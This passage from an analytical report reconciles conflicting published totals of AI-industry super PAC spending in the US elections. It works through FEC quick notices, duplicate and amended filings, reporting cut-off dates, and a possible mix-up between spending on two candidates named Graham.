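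Newsweek's reference to third-quarter filings can't be literally right for Graham's $4.5 million. In early October, Citation Needed listed $1,194,965 from American Mission in support of Graham. Building the Future, the other main spender, had reported no spending through September 30. More than $3 million of Newsweek's figure must therefore have come from October ads, unless the trackers missed another group that had spent that much. Rouhandeh may have used "Q3" loosely to mean the filings that came out in October.

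Newsweek's national total probably includes October money too. Its $18.5 million for Republicans is $2.2 million more than American Mission spent in the whole cycle, so other groups must have spent the rest. Building the Future's $2.5 million, all spent from mid-October onward, would cover the difference. But so would the roughly $2.1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, and some of that may have been spent earlier, so this evidence is weaker than the Graham figure.

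Neither argument establishes the last day in Newsweek's data. Rouhandeh could also have updated Graham's figure without updating the rest.

If Newsweek's data did run to the end of October, the later cut-off explains only a modest part of why its total was higher than CNBC's. The Leading the Future network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, and about $10 million by the end. At that pace, ten more days would add about $3 million, or a fifth of the $14.5 million gap. If Newsweek's other figures stopped in September, they would have left out three weeks of spending that CNBC counted, and matching the dates would widen the gap.

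### Duplicates, amendments and late filings

The FEC requires committees to report each independent expenditure in a quick notice and again in the next regular report. The imagined $200,000 ad would appear in a notice on October 20 and again in the December report. Adding the two sets of records would count it as $400,000.

Even a total based only on the quick notices can count the same spending twice, because when a committee amends a notice, the FEC's downloadable file keeps the original entries alongside the new ones. The FEC's *Independent expenditures file description* warns that totals will be too high unless users look for repeated dates and amounts and check which reports are amendments. If the PAC amended its notice to correct the cost of its ads from $200,000 to $210,000, a total that included both entries would show $410,000.

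The FEC's website has a filter that removes superseded versions, but it works only if committees label their filings correctly. Committees sometimes submit corrections as new notices by mistake. Under its *Version methodology*, the FEC puts filings whose status is unclear in an "unknown" category and leaves users to judge whether those filings repeat earlier ones.

Committees that report costs before they have final bills are likely to correct those figures later. In June, Guardrails Alliance described its two payments for Alex Bores, $175,000 and $110,000, as estimates.

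The Bores race also offers a test of how much duplicates could matter. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows five amounts that Jobs and Democracy PAC reported at least three times each between June 15 and 17:

| Amount | Entries | Total for the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| $294,142 | 6 | $1,470,710 |
| $114,285 | 5 | $457,140 |
| $144,558 | 3 | $289,116 |
| $100,000 | 3 | $200,000 |
| $66,600 | 3 | $133,200 |
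| **All repeats** | | **$2,550,166** |

The repeated entries are large enough to account for the $2 million difference between published totals for the PAC's spending on Bores. The June 15 entries are especially suspicious because two payments of $294,142 and one of $144,558 appear in the list and then again a few lines later, as they would if a notice had been filed twice. But a PAC can also buy several identical blocks of advertising, and if every repeat were a mistake, the total would be about $12.5 million, lower than either published figure.

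Totals can also be too low because a committee files late or a tracker takes time to load new records. Citation Needed warns on the same page that recent spending may not yet appear. Quick notices also leave out spending below the thresholds, though those amounts are too small to explain gaps of millions of dollars.

The FEC can impose civil penalties of up to $29,027, or more for repeat offenders, on committees that file periodic reports late. It handles late 24-hour and 48-hour notices separately, through its enforcement process. In late October it lacked the quorum to act on complaints, so a PAC that missed a notice deadline just before the election had little reason to fear a quick penalty.

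### The Graham discrepancy

The published totals for Darline Graham fell as well as rose:

| Source | Date | AI money supporting Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | Early October | $1.2 million, from American Mission alone |
| Rouhandeh | October 30 | $4.5 million |
| White | November 4 | Nearly $4.1 million |
| Stan | November 5 | $4.8 million |
| Gage, citing Transformer's tracker | November 6 | $3.2 million |
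| Citation Needed | Early December | $5.2 million |

Duplicates could have inflated Newsweek's figure. Counting one notice of about $400,000 twice would account for its difference from White's. But Stan's figure and the December total are both higher than Newsweek's, so $4.5 million isn't implausible for late October. If Newsweek did count a notice twice, the real total would have had to rise by about $1.1 million in the last few days of the campaign. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence of a duplicate.

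Differences in which groups were counted don't explain the gap well. Building the Future, a PAC that entered the race late, accounts for $2.51 million of the $5.2 million December total, leaving about $2.7 million for American Mission. White's $4.1 million is well above that, so it must already have included at least $1.4 million from Building the Future. For different lists to explain the gap, Newsweek would have needed to count a third group, and neither Stan nor the later tracker figures point to one.

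The stages of the election that each tally covered also explain little of the difference. White counted the primary runoff and the general election, while Newsweek counted the whole cycle. The whole-cycle count would be higher only if a pro-AI group had supported Darline Graham before the runoff. Citation Needed's early-October page listed American Mission as supporting her only in the runoff and the general election.

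Two candidates named Graham ran for the seat. Senator Lindsey Graham won renomination in June and died about a month later, according to AdImpact's *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*. Darline Graham then ran in a special primary for the nomination. American Mission had spent $374,286 supporting Lindsey Graham. Adding this to White's figure gives almost $4.5 million, which matches Newsweek's total. A search of the South Carolina Senate records by surname could easily combine spending on the two candidates.

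This match holds only if White's figure was complete when Newsweek did its count, but White's tracker later raised its total to $5.2 million. Ads supporting Graham would have been pointless after the election, so White's November 4 article apparently left out about $1.1 million in campaign spending. White published the article at 9:14 on the morning after the vote and may have used a total compiled several days earlier.

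A delay in White's data is therefore the best explanation. It could easily account for the $400,000 difference, and it fits the rise from Newsweek's $4.5 million to Stan's $4.8 million and then $5.2 million. Gage's lower figure probably reflects a similar delay in Transformer's tracker. The later total might contain duplicates, but both trackers list about $2.5 million for Building the Future, so any error would have to be in the American Mission portion.

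### Totals after the election

By early December, Citation Needed had counted $37.6 million from the Leading the Future network, in 243 independent expenditures across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22% opposed Bores, the only candidate the network spent money to defeat.

That is about $12.9 million more than the same site showed in early July. About $10 million of the increase was general-election spending, so the other $3 million or so probably went to primaries held later in the summer.

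The latest total for all AI super PACs is still Stan's $79 million, which covers 68 House and Senate seats. Stan's source, Tech Influence Watch, showed $55.5 million in mid-August, so about 30% of the total came in the last two and a half months. Some of the increase may reflect groups the site added after August.

These totals don't appear to include the reports due on December 3. Citation Needed still listed Building the Future as having raised nothing, although the group had spent $2.5 million. The group's post-election report should show where that money came from. The December reports may also add ads first shown on November 2 or 3, but most of their information about campaign ads will repeat the quick notices.

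The trackers' headline totals don't separate out the final two weeks. A rough minimum for October 21 to November 3 comes from three amounts:

- **Leading the Future's network** spent about $2.6 million on general-election races after October 26.
- **Tomorrow Together** announced $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators on October 23.
- **Public First's network** had reported $1.1 million by October 26, nearly all of it from the preceding few days.

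Together they come to about $6.2 million. The real total was probably higher, because this figure leaves out whatever Leading the Future spent between October 21 and 26, Public First's spending after that, and other groups' late ads. But it counts Tomorrow Together's planned campaign as money already spent, and it assumes that The Intercept included Building the Future in its October 26 count. If The Intercept didn't, part of the apparent $2.6 million increase came from adding another committee.

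Much of the late money seems to have gone to supporting Graham. Even if all of American Mission's early-October total was for the runoff, about $4 million of the final $5.2 million was for the general election. The Intercept's analysis implies that the network had spent only about $2.3 million on the general election by October 26. On the same assumption about Building the Future, the network spent at least $1.7 million more supporting Graham in the last eight days, about two thirds of its total spending in that time.
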